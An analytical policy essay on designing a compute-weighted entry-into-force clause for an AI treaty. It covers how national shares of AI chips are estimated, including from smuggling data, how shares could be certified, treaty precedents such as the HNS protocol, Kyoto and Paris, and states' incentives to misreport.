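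Governments may refuse to say how many chips their military and intelligence clusters have or where they are. Classified work may also run on commercial hardware. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, the British agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secrets on Amazon's platform. Drafters could leave military chips out of both the national shares and the world total, but a government could then relabel civilian chips as military. If a state with 4 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents declared 1 million of them military, its share would fall from 25 to 20 percent, and the threshold would no longer show how much compute the treaty did not cover.

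If military chips count, governments would have to declare at least a total, which others could compare with chip sales. A rule that assigns chips by location would also need an exception for military bases abroad. A host government usually cannot inspect another country's military systems, so chips there should count for the state whose forces run them.

The clause needs a rule for developers with offices in several countries mainly if it counts companies instead of chips. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but has an American parent. The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, a draft treaty on taxing the largest multinationals, would count each corporate group for the country where its ultimate parent resides. To enter into force, the convention needs ratification by at least 30 states that together hold at least 600 of roughly 1,000 points.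 The United States has 486 points, China 94 and Hong Kong 88.

Counting each corporate group for the state of its ultimate parent prevents double counting, because a group has only one ultimate parent, but it ignores differences in size. Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement* lists the main tests for coverage as revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent, and a group that barely passes both counts as much as the largest. In an AI treaty, the same rule would count DeepMind as American even though Britain could regulate its London laboratory. A laboratory owned equally by companies from two countries might have no single parent, so the clause would have to split its weight or credit it to the state where most of its researchers worked.

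## Estimating national compute shares

Counting each chip toward the state where it is located requires knowing where the chips are. No register records this, so researchers infer national shares from customs records, chip makers' accounts, lists of known clusters and the power supply of data centres. All of these methods put the United States far ahead of China, but their estimates differ by several percentage points. Smuggling is the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimates for China.

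### Customs records

Almost every advanced AI chip crosses a border after packaging in Taiwan. A customs estimate starts with a country's imports of AI hardware, subtracts its re-exports and adds any chips it makes for itself. If a country imports $10 billion worth of servers and re-exports $4 billion worth, it keeps $6 billion worth. At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, that is 300,000 H100-equivalents.

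The customs-based shares of 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China come from the Chip Imports explorer, which Epoch AI published on 27 October 2026. The explorer combines customs records with data on domestic production.

Customs codes make it hard to separate AI hardware from other electronics. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia files computer systems under code 8471.50 and separate accelerators under 8473.30, and that the codes alone are not enough to tell an AI server from a cheap laptop. For *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) had to build a classification tool from a language model to identify the relevant codes in American trade data. He also found that Mexico is a key market for imports and exports of these products. If a chip goes to Mexico for assembly and returns inside a server, an analyst who looks only at imports could count it twice.

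Two countries may also record the same trade differently. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate would therefore count most of those servers in Malaysia if it used Malaysian export data, but in China if it used Chinese import data. Some shipments are mislabelled in both countries' records. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that smugglers had declared as electric components.

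Epoch AI says in its summary of the explorer that China's share includes chips made domestically, but does not say whether it includes smuggled ones. The estimate probably includes some, since Chinese customs recorded servers that Malaysia did not. Its size also suggests this. On the figures below, China's legal imports and domestic production come to about 7 percent of the world total, and smuggled chips would bring that to 9 or 10 percent. This comparison is weak evidence, because the explorer also covers part of 2026, when the world total was larger.

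### Chip sales

Company accounts are the best source for the world total. Epoch AI takes the quarterly revenue Nvidia reports from AI chips and servers, splits it among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price to get the number sold. For example, if Nvidia earned $24 billion from a model estimated to sell for $30,000, the method gives 800,000 chips, but if the real price was $33,000, Nvidia sold only about 727,000. Epoch AI checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025.

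*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset that covers the other major chip designers too. The figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 comes from this dataset. Bookkeeping errors can also distort estimates. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a related dataset on chip owners, in which it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category. The error had inflated the world total by about 5 percent.

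Sales figures rarely show where a chip ended up, but China is a partial exception because Nvidia designed several models specifically for Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, one of these models, before the United States restricted them in April 2025. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, so they amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk added up every channel through which Chinese companies get compute:

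| Channel | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **about 2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

About 1.8 million of these chips are in China, 9 percent of the world total. If the clause instead counted chips toward the customer's country, China's share would be about 14 percent.

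A colleague reached nearly the same total by estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its models. ChinaTalk still claims confidence only within an order of magnitude. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the government counted 16-bit operations, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but only 800,000 if it counted 8-bit operations.

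### Catalogues of known clusters

Researchers can also list clusters and add up their compute by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the main dataset of this kind, which draws on public information. Each entry records a cluster's chips, owner, location and power capacity where these are known, along with a rating of how certain the information is. If nobody has disclosed the number of chips, the researchers may estimate it from the power capacity.

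Epoch AI calculated from this dataset that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of global AI cluster performance and China 15 percent. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's compute, so these shares are right only if it covers about the same proportion of each country's compute. Suppose two countries have 80 and 20 percent of the world's compute, and the dataset includes 10 percent of the first country's chips and 15 percent of the second's. The second country would then appear to have 27 percent.

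The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound on China's compute, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. China's share could still be below 15 percent, because the catalogue may miss even more American compute, especially when companies spread it over many sites. This could partly explain why the cluster estimate for China is higher than the customs estimate.

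Counting unbuilt clusters can cause a much larger distortion. One ranking based on cluster data puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world. It almost certainly includes planned sites, because China was second among the clusters that existed in May 2025. Epoch AI's table lists planned and existing clusters together. One of its largest entries is the second phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi, with 20 million H100-equivalents planned for 2030. That is about as much compute as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

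That entry is a rough conversion from the 5 gigawatts announced for the campus, and allows for better chips that might exist by 2030. It implies 250 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1,000 watts for a site in Georgia planned for 2026. The table also lists 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Stargate UAE, which is part of the same campus, so adding the two entries would probably count some capacity twice. Another entry of 20 million is for a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI rates as unlikely.

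China does badly in a ranking of planned clusters because its companies publish few plans. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of such clusters for lack of information. A ratification clause could avoid the problem by counting only installed chips, although governments would then need evidence of which chips each site contains on a given date.

### Data-centre power

Permits, utility records and company announcements often give a site's power capacity. Satellite images can fill some gaps, as in Cottier and Bye's study of the Huawei campus. To estimate compute from power capacity, analysts also need to know which chips the site uses and how full it is. A 300-megawatt site can power 300,000 H100-equivalents if each needs 1,000 watts, or 500,000 if each needs 600 watts.

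Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, estimate power but not compute, because their aim is to estimate emissions. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres and looked for evidence of AI hardware or AI workloads at each. They screened 451 likely candidates, and 181 met their criteria. They then used a machine-learning model to identify features that these sites tend to share, such as liquid cooling and high power per rack, and used those features to find other sites that probably run AI.

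For borderline sites, they repeated the classification 5,000 times with small changes. A site that qualified 3,500 times would get a weight of 0.7, so 70 percent of its electricity would count towards the AI total. They used reported power figures where they could, and otherwise estimated power from the number of racks, the floor space or, failing those, the number of chips. For example, 5,000 racks at 40 kilowatts each would draw 200 megawatts.

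Xie and colleagues estimate that AI-oriented capacity in 2024 was 13.8 gigawatts, of which the United States had 9.2 gigawatts, or 67 percent. They also estimate that AI data centres used 57.2 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, with a range of only 54.8 to 59.1. The range includes uncertainty about matters such as how heavily sites run and when they opened, but not about which sites run AI, and any secret data centres would be missing from the estimate. The true error is therefore probably much larger, particularly for China.

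Xie and colleagues treat planned sites differently in their 2030 projection, including announced projects but reducing their capacity according to how far along they are. This gives the United States 35.3 gigawatts, China 2.5 and the United Kingdom 1.4. The United Arab Emirates is not in the top three, even though the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would have twice China's projected capacity if completed.

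### How far the estimates agree

| Method | Period | United States (%) | China (%) |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Customs records and domestic production (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 72 | about 10 |
| Known clusters (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75 | 15 |
| AI-oriented power capacity (Xie and colleagues) | 2024 | 67 | – |
| Legal imports, domestic production and smuggling (ChinaTalk) | End of 2025 | – | about 9 |

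Xie and colleagues' electricity figures imply that China and South Korea together used 13 percent of the world total in 2024, so China alone must have used less than 13 percent.

These estimates are close, given how differently researchers made them. But with a threshold of 70 percent, the United States could bring a treaty into force alone according to the customs and cluster estimates, while it would fall 3 points short according to the power estimate. Drafters should avoid setting the threshold so close to one country's share, or at least agree first on how to estimate the shares.

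Estimates of national compute shares disagree partly because they cover different dates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, equal to a tenth of the computing power of all the chips sold by the end of 2025. An estimate for 2024 therefore leaves out most of the chips that now exist.

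### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval). The median, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, so it fits a clause that counts chips by location.

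Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, using evidence of diversion and evidence of resale. Diversion is when a chip leaves the legitimate supply chain, which every smuggled chip must do. Resale is when the chip then passes to a Chinese buyer, which happens to almost all of them. If both kinds of evidence were complete, they would give the same number.

The diversion estimate starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. With a detection rate of 10 percent, it would be 1.5 million, and with 80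 percent, about 190,000.

Epoch AI assumes a median detection rate of 25 percent. Its range is roughly the one in this example, though a footnote gives 60 percent as the upper end. It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. These comparisons are plausible, since catching one smuggler often exposes earlier shipments, but they don't measure chip smuggling itself. The detection rate adds more uncertainty to the diversion estimate than any other assumption.

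The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells, then adds the chips that buyers import without a vendor. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, and for most periods it assumes each vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 vendors sold an average of 1,600 chips each and handled 82 percent of the trade, smugglers would have brought in about 146,000 chips in 2024.

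Much of this method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

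The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale method gives a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined them by averaging simulated values from each, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified if the errors are mostly independent. They may not be, because both methods use some of the same news reports and may count some of the same chips, so the combined range could be too narrow.

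Agreement with earlier estimates is not very strong support either. ChinaTalk's median of 452,000 is well within Epoch AI's range, but ChinaTalk used CNAS's estimate for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to a single case, in which prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion.

Two cases make up most of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's table. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure has since become more doubtful. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia at first failed to find about 50,000 of the company's 136,000 chips, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses.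 Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Other evidence points to a higher total. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government and corporate records and trade data to trace how restricted chips reach China, including through universities. Some of these purchases may bypass the vendors that journalists can find. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent, that would be at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the top of Epoch AI's range. But they published in December 2026, so their figure may include almost a year of later smuggling.

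### When the error would decide the outcome

Smuggling moves chips between countries without changing the world total. Suppose the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including 1.3 million in China from legal imports and domestic production, roughly as Epoch AI's proportions imply. If smugglers brought another x million into China, its share would be (1.3 + x) / 20.

| Smuggled into China (H100-equivalents) | Total in China | China's share (%) | All other states (%) |
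| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 1.30 million | 6.5 | 93.5 |
| 290,000 | 1.59 million | 8.0 | 92.0 |
| 660,000 | 1.96 million | 9.8 | 90.2 |
| 1.6 million | 2.90 million | 14.5 | 85.5 |

The uncertainty about smuggling alone therefore leaves China's share between 8 and 14.5 percent. If every state except China ratified, the treaty would clearly meet a threshold of 75 percent and clearly miss one of 95 percent. At 90 percent, it would be in force only if China had no more than 2 million H100-equivalents, which means no more than 700,000 smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled, so the treaty would have only a slightly better than even chance of being in force.

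The same uncertainty can matter when China ratifies. If the threshold were 82 percent and the United States had 72 percent, the two countries could bring the treaty into force together only if China had at least 10 percent, which again depends on whether smugglers moved more than 700,000 H100-equivalents. In general, if China ratifies and the threshold is q percent, it is unclear whether the ratifying states meet it when those other than China hold between q − 14.5 and q − 8 percent. For a threshold of 80 percent, this range is 65.5 to 72 percent, which is close to the estimates for the United States alone.

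The effect of a correction also depends on which country the chips were wrongly assigned to. If the data placed chips in Malaysia that had been smuggled to a ratifying state, and Malaysia had not ratified, correcting the mistake would raise the ratifying states' total. If Malaysia had also ratified, the total would stay the same. Errors in national shares can therefore affect whether the threshold is met only when they assign a ratifying state's compute to a non-ratifying state, or the reverse.

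Resolving individual cases would help only a little. China's estimated share would be about 0.6 percentage points higher if inspectors proved that all the disputed Megaspeed chips were in China than if they proved that none were. The detection rate matters much more, because it determines how many cases nobody knows about.

Other errors widen the range. China would have about 6 percent of world compute under ChinaTalk's lowest estimates for legal imports and domestic production and Epoch AI's lowest for smuggling, and about 16 percent under the highest estimates. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, because the errors would all have to be in the same direction. An error of 5 percent in the world total, like the one Epoch AI corrected, would change China's median share by only about half a percentage point.

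## Certifying the shares for legal effect

Estimates of China's share of world compute range from 8 to 14.5 percent, but a weighted clause needs a single figure for each state on a known date, because a treaty is either in force or not. It also needs a rule that every government must accept the result, even if better evidence turns up later. Otherwise, a state that disliked the outcome could recalculate the shares and argue that the treaty had never bound it. Certification gives an estimate this legal effect but doesn't make it more accurate.

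### What a depositary can decide

Article 76 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets negotiators name one or more states, an international organisation or its head as depositary, and requires the depositary to act impartially. Most of the duties in Article 77 are clerical. The depositary keeps the original text, sends out certified copies, receives ratifications, checks that they are in proper form and tells states when it has received the required number. Article 77 refers only to the number of ratifications, so a weighted threshold would require the depositary to do more than the article lists.

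The UN Secretary-General, depositary for over 500 treaties, has checked weighted conditions before. The UN's *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) describes a 1984 protocol on paying for air pollution monitoring in Europe. The protocol needed 19 ratifications from states and organisations whose UN assessment rates, the percentages that set contributions to the UN budget, added up to more than 40 percent. The total included Switzerland, which was not yet a UN member but had a rate as an observer. The Secretary-General also had to check the tonnage condition in IMCO's founding convention, and first notified the chairman of IMCO's Preparatory Committee. Neither case seems to have required a choice between competing figures.

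When states disagree about a fact, the depositary usually refers the question to others. Under Article 77, a dispute between a state and the depositary goes to the signatories and the states that have ratified, or to the competent body of the organisation concerned. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) explains that the Secretary-General considers it outside the office's competence to decide whether a disputed territory is a state, and asks the General Assembly instead. A ratification from Taiwan would raise this question of statehood.

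A disputed chip count would be at least as awkward. If the depositary ruled that a country had 2.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.6 million, that ruling alone might determine whether the treaty bound the country's rivals. The losing side would then have little reason to see the depositary as neutral. The UN's treaty lawyers also have no way to inspect a data centre.

The United States and China might prefer to share the job of depositary, as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States did for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But if they added up the shares differently, one could announce that the treaty was in force while the other denied it. The UN Secretary-General refuses to be a joint depositary, partly because depositaries may follow different practices.

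### Four ways to fix the figures

Drafters can spare the depositary these judgments by giving the decision to someone else. The times below are rough guesses for an AI agreement.

| Procedure | Who supplies the data | Who can object | Time needed | In a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table agreed with the treaty text | Negotiating governments | Any negotiating state, before adoption | As long as the negotiations | Negotiators compromise or have no table |
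| Declaration with each ratification | Each ratifying state | Nobody, unless the clause allows challenges | Months to prepare, days to add up | The declared figure stands |
| Named outside source | A research group, company or agency | Nobody formally | Days after publication | The published figure stands |
| Expert panel | Governments, chip makers and the panel's own research | Any state, within a set period | Six months or more | The finding stands unless enough states reject it |

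An agreed table of shares leaves the least to argue about later. Kyoto had one, and so did two commodity agreements in the United Nations handbook. The terms of reference of the International Copper Study Group (1989) could take effect only once states with 80 percent of the copper trade had joined, and those of the jute group (2001) required states with 60 percent of the jute trade. In both cases, an annex set out the shares. The figures need not be right, as long as every government accepts them. But customs records cover trade in copper and jute, while a compute table would depend partly on facts that governments keep secret. Negotiators would probably bargain over the shares as they would over any other term.

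With declarations, the depositary only has to check that each state has filed one in the proper form. This is quick, but each state certifies its own share. Declarations also don't cover states that have not ratified, and their compute must also be counted to tell whether a percentage threshold has been met.

An outside source works best when it exists for another purpose. UN assessment rates suited the air pollution protocol because a higher rate costs a country money, so governments had no wish to inflate theirs. Nothing similar exists for compute. The nearest candidate is probably Epoch AI's work, but its *AI Chip Sales* dataset warns that its estimates "should not be viewed as precise figures" and covers only the largest chip designers. A clause that relied on it would have to name an edition, since a correction or a change of method could otherwise bring a treaty into force overnight.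 It would also put the researchers under pressure they never agreed to.

A panel can deal with secrecy and conflicting evidence, but its usefulness depends on what happens when states disagree with it. The 2010 protocol on hazardous cargo, described below, has a suitable default rule for changes to its liability limits. Once a committee adopts a change, states have 18 months to object, and the change takes effect for everyone unless at least a quarter of them object. An AI agreement could use the same rule with a 60-day objection period.

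Scher and colleagues chose the opposite default for urgent changes to the compute limits in their draft treaty. The changes apply immediately but lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves them. If that rule applied to certification, either country could block a finding by doing nothing.

Combining national declarations with a panel would probably work better than a panel alone. Each state's declaration of its compute could stand unless another state challenged it. The panel would rule on challenged figures and estimate the compute of states that declared nothing. Few countries have enough chips to be worth challenging, so the panel might have only a handful of cases.

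### The hazardous cargo protocol

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention, which covers accidents at sea involving substances such as chemicals and liquefied gas, provides the clearest test of declarations. Shipowners pay compensation up to a limit, and a fund covers further damage. The companies that receive hazardous cargo in member countries finance the fund, so it can work only if the members together receive enough cargo.

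Governments adopted the convention in 1996, but it never entered into force in its original form. IMO's *Protocol of 2010 to the International Convention on Liability and Compensation* (2010), which governments adopted to revive it, acknowledges that certain issues had held the convention back. The amendments suggest what those issues were, since they limit contributions to bulk cargo, change who can pay for liquefied natural gas and add penalties for failing to report.

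Article 21 of the protocol sets these conditions for entry into force:

- At least twelve states have ratified, including four with at least 2 million gross tons of shipping each.
- In the previous calendar year, companies in those states received at least 40 million tonnes of cargo that counts towards the fund's general account.

The protocol takes effect 18 months later. Cargo counts for the country where a ship finally unloads it, so cargo that changes ships in Singapore on its way to Rotterdam counts only for the Netherlands.

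Article 20 requires a state to report the previous year's cargo when it ratifies, and the depositary, IMO's Secretary-General, must refuse a ratification that comes without a report. The state must then file a new report by 31 May every year until the protocol takes effect. If it misses one, it temporarily stops counting as a contracting state. Once the protocol is in effect, the fund can withhold compensation for most damage in a country that has not reported, but not for death or injury.

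By January 2026, more than fifteen years after adoption, only eight states had ratified. They had received 22,153,250 tonnes of relevant cargo in 2024, little more than half the required total (IMO and IOPC Funds, *Facilitation of the Entry into Force and Harmonized Interpretation*, 2026). In April 2026 Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified together, bringing the number of states to exactly twelve. They reported nearly 28 million tonnes for 2025, according to the shipping news site Riviera (2026).

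Adding that to the other eight states' 2024 figure would have given about 50 million tonnes, but the clause required 2025 figures, and some were still missing. On 29 May, all twelve reports were in. The total was 49,484,117 tonnes, according to the HNS Convention (2026) website, and the protocol will enter into force on 29 November 2027. On 30 June, Finland became the thirteenth state to ratify.

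The reporting duty clearly produced data. All eight early members reported their 2024 cargo in the first half of 2025, and the depositary could confirm the final total about six weeks after the four ratifications by adding up twelve numbers. The duty probably also slowed ratification, because a government had to find the companies that received any of more than 2,000 substances and collect their figures before it got any benefit from the treaty. IMO and the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which are setting up the new fund, ran workshops on reporting, built a searchable list of the substances, and noted that requests for help had become more frequent and more complex.

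Reporting was probably not the only obstacle. The four countries that ratified in April had announced with Finland that they would coordinate ratification to ensure a level playing field, which suggests they worried about burdening their own companies while their neighbours stayed out. A compute treaty would have this problem as well as the reporting one.

The annual reports also gave every member a way to delay the protocol. There were exactly twelve states in May 2026, so if one had failed to report, it would apparently have been suspended, leaving only eleven. No state did this, but most had little reason to, because the protocol posed no threat comparable to a limit on AI development.

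The cargo threshold is an absolute amount, so nobody had to estimate how much the rest of the world received. An AI agreement could require ratification by states with a combined 8 million H100-equivalents. The depositary would need no data from states outside the agreement, but the growth of compute would quickly weaken the threshold. If 8 million were half the world total when governments adopted the treaty, it would be about 15 percent a year later at the 3.3-fold annual growth that Emberson found.

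### Getting the data before the treaty exists

The 120-day chip inventory in the draft by Scher and colleagues would list every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would then update the list at least every 90 days. If the same treaty had a compute-weighted threshold, it could not take effect until somebody knew the national totals, but the duty to count chips would begin only after it took effect.

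A trigger needs much less detail than that register. Two hundred clusters of 50 H100-equivalents each would make up 0.06 percent of a world total of 16 million. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to identify clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, and the smallest within two years. They also think relatively few sites hold the vast majority of AI chips. A count of large sites might therefore be enough to certify shares.

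States could declare those sites voluntarily. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path towards their treaty in which the United States and China exchange confidential annual reports on the locations and capacities of their data centres, and other countries later start making their own disclosures. Confidential reports would not be enough for certification, because other governments would have to accept totals they could not check. Publishing national totals while keeping locations secret might be a workable compromise. The treaty could also follow the HNS protocol and bar ratification without a declaration, since clauses on ratification apply from the day negotiators adopt the text.

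Voluntary declarations would still leave out countries that did not intend to join. Chip makers' sales records can fill this gap because they give a world total without requiring any government to report its own chips. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales estimates span about a factor of two, and the estimates are strongest for Nvidia and weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips. The companies know how many chips they sold, so audited figures would remove most of that uncertainty.

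Access to those figures would depend on a few governments. Four of the five designers that Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) are American, and the fifth, Huawei, is Chinese. If the US government refused to let its companies disclose the figures, certification would have to rely on outside estimates.

A preparatory commission could collect both kinds of data. The conference that adopted the HNS protocol gave similar work to the IOPC Funds' secretariat, which hired a software company to build an online reporting system. The system was finished in September 2025, before the conditions for entry into force had been met. But the IOPC Funds already existed and had staff experienced in oil spill compensation. An AI commission would have to start from nothing, and companies would have to trust it with commercial secrets. If negotiators created it only when they adopted the treaty,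 setting it up could easily take longer than the first ratifications.

Counting chips early could also give states more time to hide them. Scher and colleagues worry about this when chips are registered in stages, and a survey before the treaty takes effect would give states even more time. Several years of past sales records would help, because a government cannot easily erase records of its chip purchases that another country holds.

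### Incentives to misreport

A false compute figure can help or hurt the state that reports it, depending on whether that state has ratified. If R is the reported compute of the states that have ratified and N is that of all other states, the treaty's coverage is R / (R + N). A ratifying state's report changes both the numerator and the denominator, while a non-ratifying state's report changes only the denominator.

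Suppose the threshold is 75 percent and ratifying states actually have 14.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 74 percent. One state misreports its stock by a million. The last column shows the result if the clause takes the world total from audited sales records instead of adding up national reports.

| Report | Coverage if the total is the sum of reports (%) | Coverage if the total is fixed at 20 million (%) |
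| --- | ---: | ---: |
| All states report accurately | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| A ratifying state overstates | 75.2 | 79.0 |
| A ratifying state understates | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| An outsider overstates | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| An outsider understates | 77.9 | 74.0 |

When the total is the sum of states' reports, a false report from an outsider changes the ratified share almost three times as much as an equally large one from a ratifying state. For small errors, the ratio is R/N, the ratifying states' compute divided by the outsiders', so it grows as more states ratify. A high threshold therefore makes the last few outsiders' figures especially important, although those states have not committed to reporting honestly.

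The most worrying case is a state outside the treaty that hides its chips. Governments might do this anyway to conceal military capacity or avoid later limits. Under a weighted clause, hiding chips would also make the treaty's coverage look higher, which could bring the treaty into force for the state's rivals while the state itself remained free to train. If a state that had ratified hid chips, coverage would look lower. That would work against a state that wanted the treaty to start, but it would suit one that had ratified for appearances and hoped for a delay.

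A state that has not ratified might overstate its compute to make its ratification seem indispensable. If it had 4.5 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, the other states could reach 77.5 percent without it. If it claimed another million, their maximum would fall to 73.8 percent, below the 75 percent threshold, and it could demand concessions for joining. Once it ratified, the exaggerated figure would count towards the threshold, and the treaty would take effect covering less compute than its members thought.

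Exaggeration is easier to expose than understatement, because inspectors can ask to see the declared chips, but to catch understatement they have to find chips the state denies having. Charges can also discourage exaggeration. A government that inflated its HNS figures would risk higher bills for its own importers, and an AI agreement could similarly base membership fees on declared compute. But fees would give states another reason to understate their compute, which is already harder to detect.

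Fixing the world total from sales records would remove outsiders' influence over the result, but it would also give a ratifying state's false report about four times the effect, as the table shows. The change is probably still worthwhile, because the treaty can require ratifying states to admit inspectors as a condition of having their chips counted. Any chips a ratifying state hid would then count as outside the treaty, so the error would delay entry into force rather than trigger it too early.

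The HNS penalty for a missing report would be risky in a compute treaty. If a state with 20 percent of world compute regretted its ratification, it could skip a report, be suspended and remove its 20 points from the total without the embarrassment of withdrawing. It would be safer to keep the state's ratification in place and let the panel fill in the missing figure.

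## Frozen reference years and updated shares

A certified share describes one moment, and national shares of compute can change a good deal while parliaments debate a treaty. The clause therefore needs a reference date, the year or day whose data determine each state's share. The Kyoto Protocol used a year well before its adoption, the Paris Agreement used the latest figures available on the day of its adoption, and shipping treaties use shares that are recalculated until enough states have ratified.

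### What the 1990 date did for Russia

Kyoto's shares were based on 1990 emissions, so Russia kept a weight of 17.4 percent even though its emissions had fallen by roughly a third by the time it ratified in 2004. Recalculating the official table gives an idea of how newer data would have changed the shares. The middle column cuts Russia's emissions by a third and leaves every other country at its 1990 level. The last column also raises American emissions by a fifth.

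| Share of the total (%) | 1990 data | Russia a third lower | Russia a third lower, US a fifth higher |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Russia | 17.4 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| United States | 36.1 | 38.3 | 42.7 |
| Everyone except the US and Australia | 61.8 | 59.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyone except the US, Australia and Russia | 44.4 | 47.1 | 43.8 |

The old date added about five percentage points to Russia's share, but Russia would have had a veto without them. With the United States and Australia outside the agreement, the other countries were well short of 55 percent in every column unless Russia joined. Even if Russia's emissions had been zero, the others would have reached only 53.7 percent.

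The date mattered more to the governments that wanted the protocol. In the last column, Russia's ratification would have brought the total to 55.2 percent, so close to the threshold that a small change in another country's emissions could have blocked the treaty. Updating the shares would therefore have come close to letting the United States stop Kyoto by emitting more.

If the reference year has already passed, governments can't increase their shares by building more power stations or data centres. Negotiators would still argue about which year to choose. The American share of new AI computing power has risen recently, so the United States would probably prefer a later year if it wanted more weight. A country that bought many of its chips before export controls tightened would want an earlier one.

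### The Paris snapshot

For the 55 percent threshold in the *Paris Agreement* (2015), Article 21 defined total global emissions as the most recent amount that parties to the climate convention had communicated by the day of adoption, 12 December 2015. UNFCCC officials put the figures in a table, and these were the ten largest shares if the EU counts as one party:

| Party | Share (%) | Year of the data |
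| --- | ---: | ---: |
| China | 20.09 | 2005 |
| United States | 17.89 | 2013 |
| European Union | 12.08 | 2013 |
| Russia | 7.53 | 2013 |
| India | 4.10 | 2000 |
| Japan | 3.79 | 2013 |
| Brazil | 2.48 | 2010 |
| Canada | 1.95 | 2013 |
| South Korea | 1.85 | 2012 |
| Mexico | 1.70 | 2013 |

The snapshot combined figures from different years, some from 1990, and had no figures for five countries, including Libya and South Sudan. According to a note under the table, the total was not an accurate estimate of global emissions and should be used only for Article 21.

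Mixing old and new data probably understated the shares of fast-growing countries whose data were old. If China's emissions had grown by half since 2005, its share would have been 27.4 percent instead of 20.09 percent, and the American share would have fallen to 16.3 percent. Neither country alone could have blocked the agreement on either set of figures, which may be why the discrepancy caused so little trouble.

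Using figures from different dates would badly distort states' shares of compute. World capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a figure that is 18 months old is too low by a factor of about six. Two states with equal stocks of chips would appear to have 86 and 14 percent of their combined total if one reported today's stock and the other reported its stock from 18 months ago. A snapshot of compute therefore has to use the same day for every state, and the certifying panel should adjust any figure from an earlier date.

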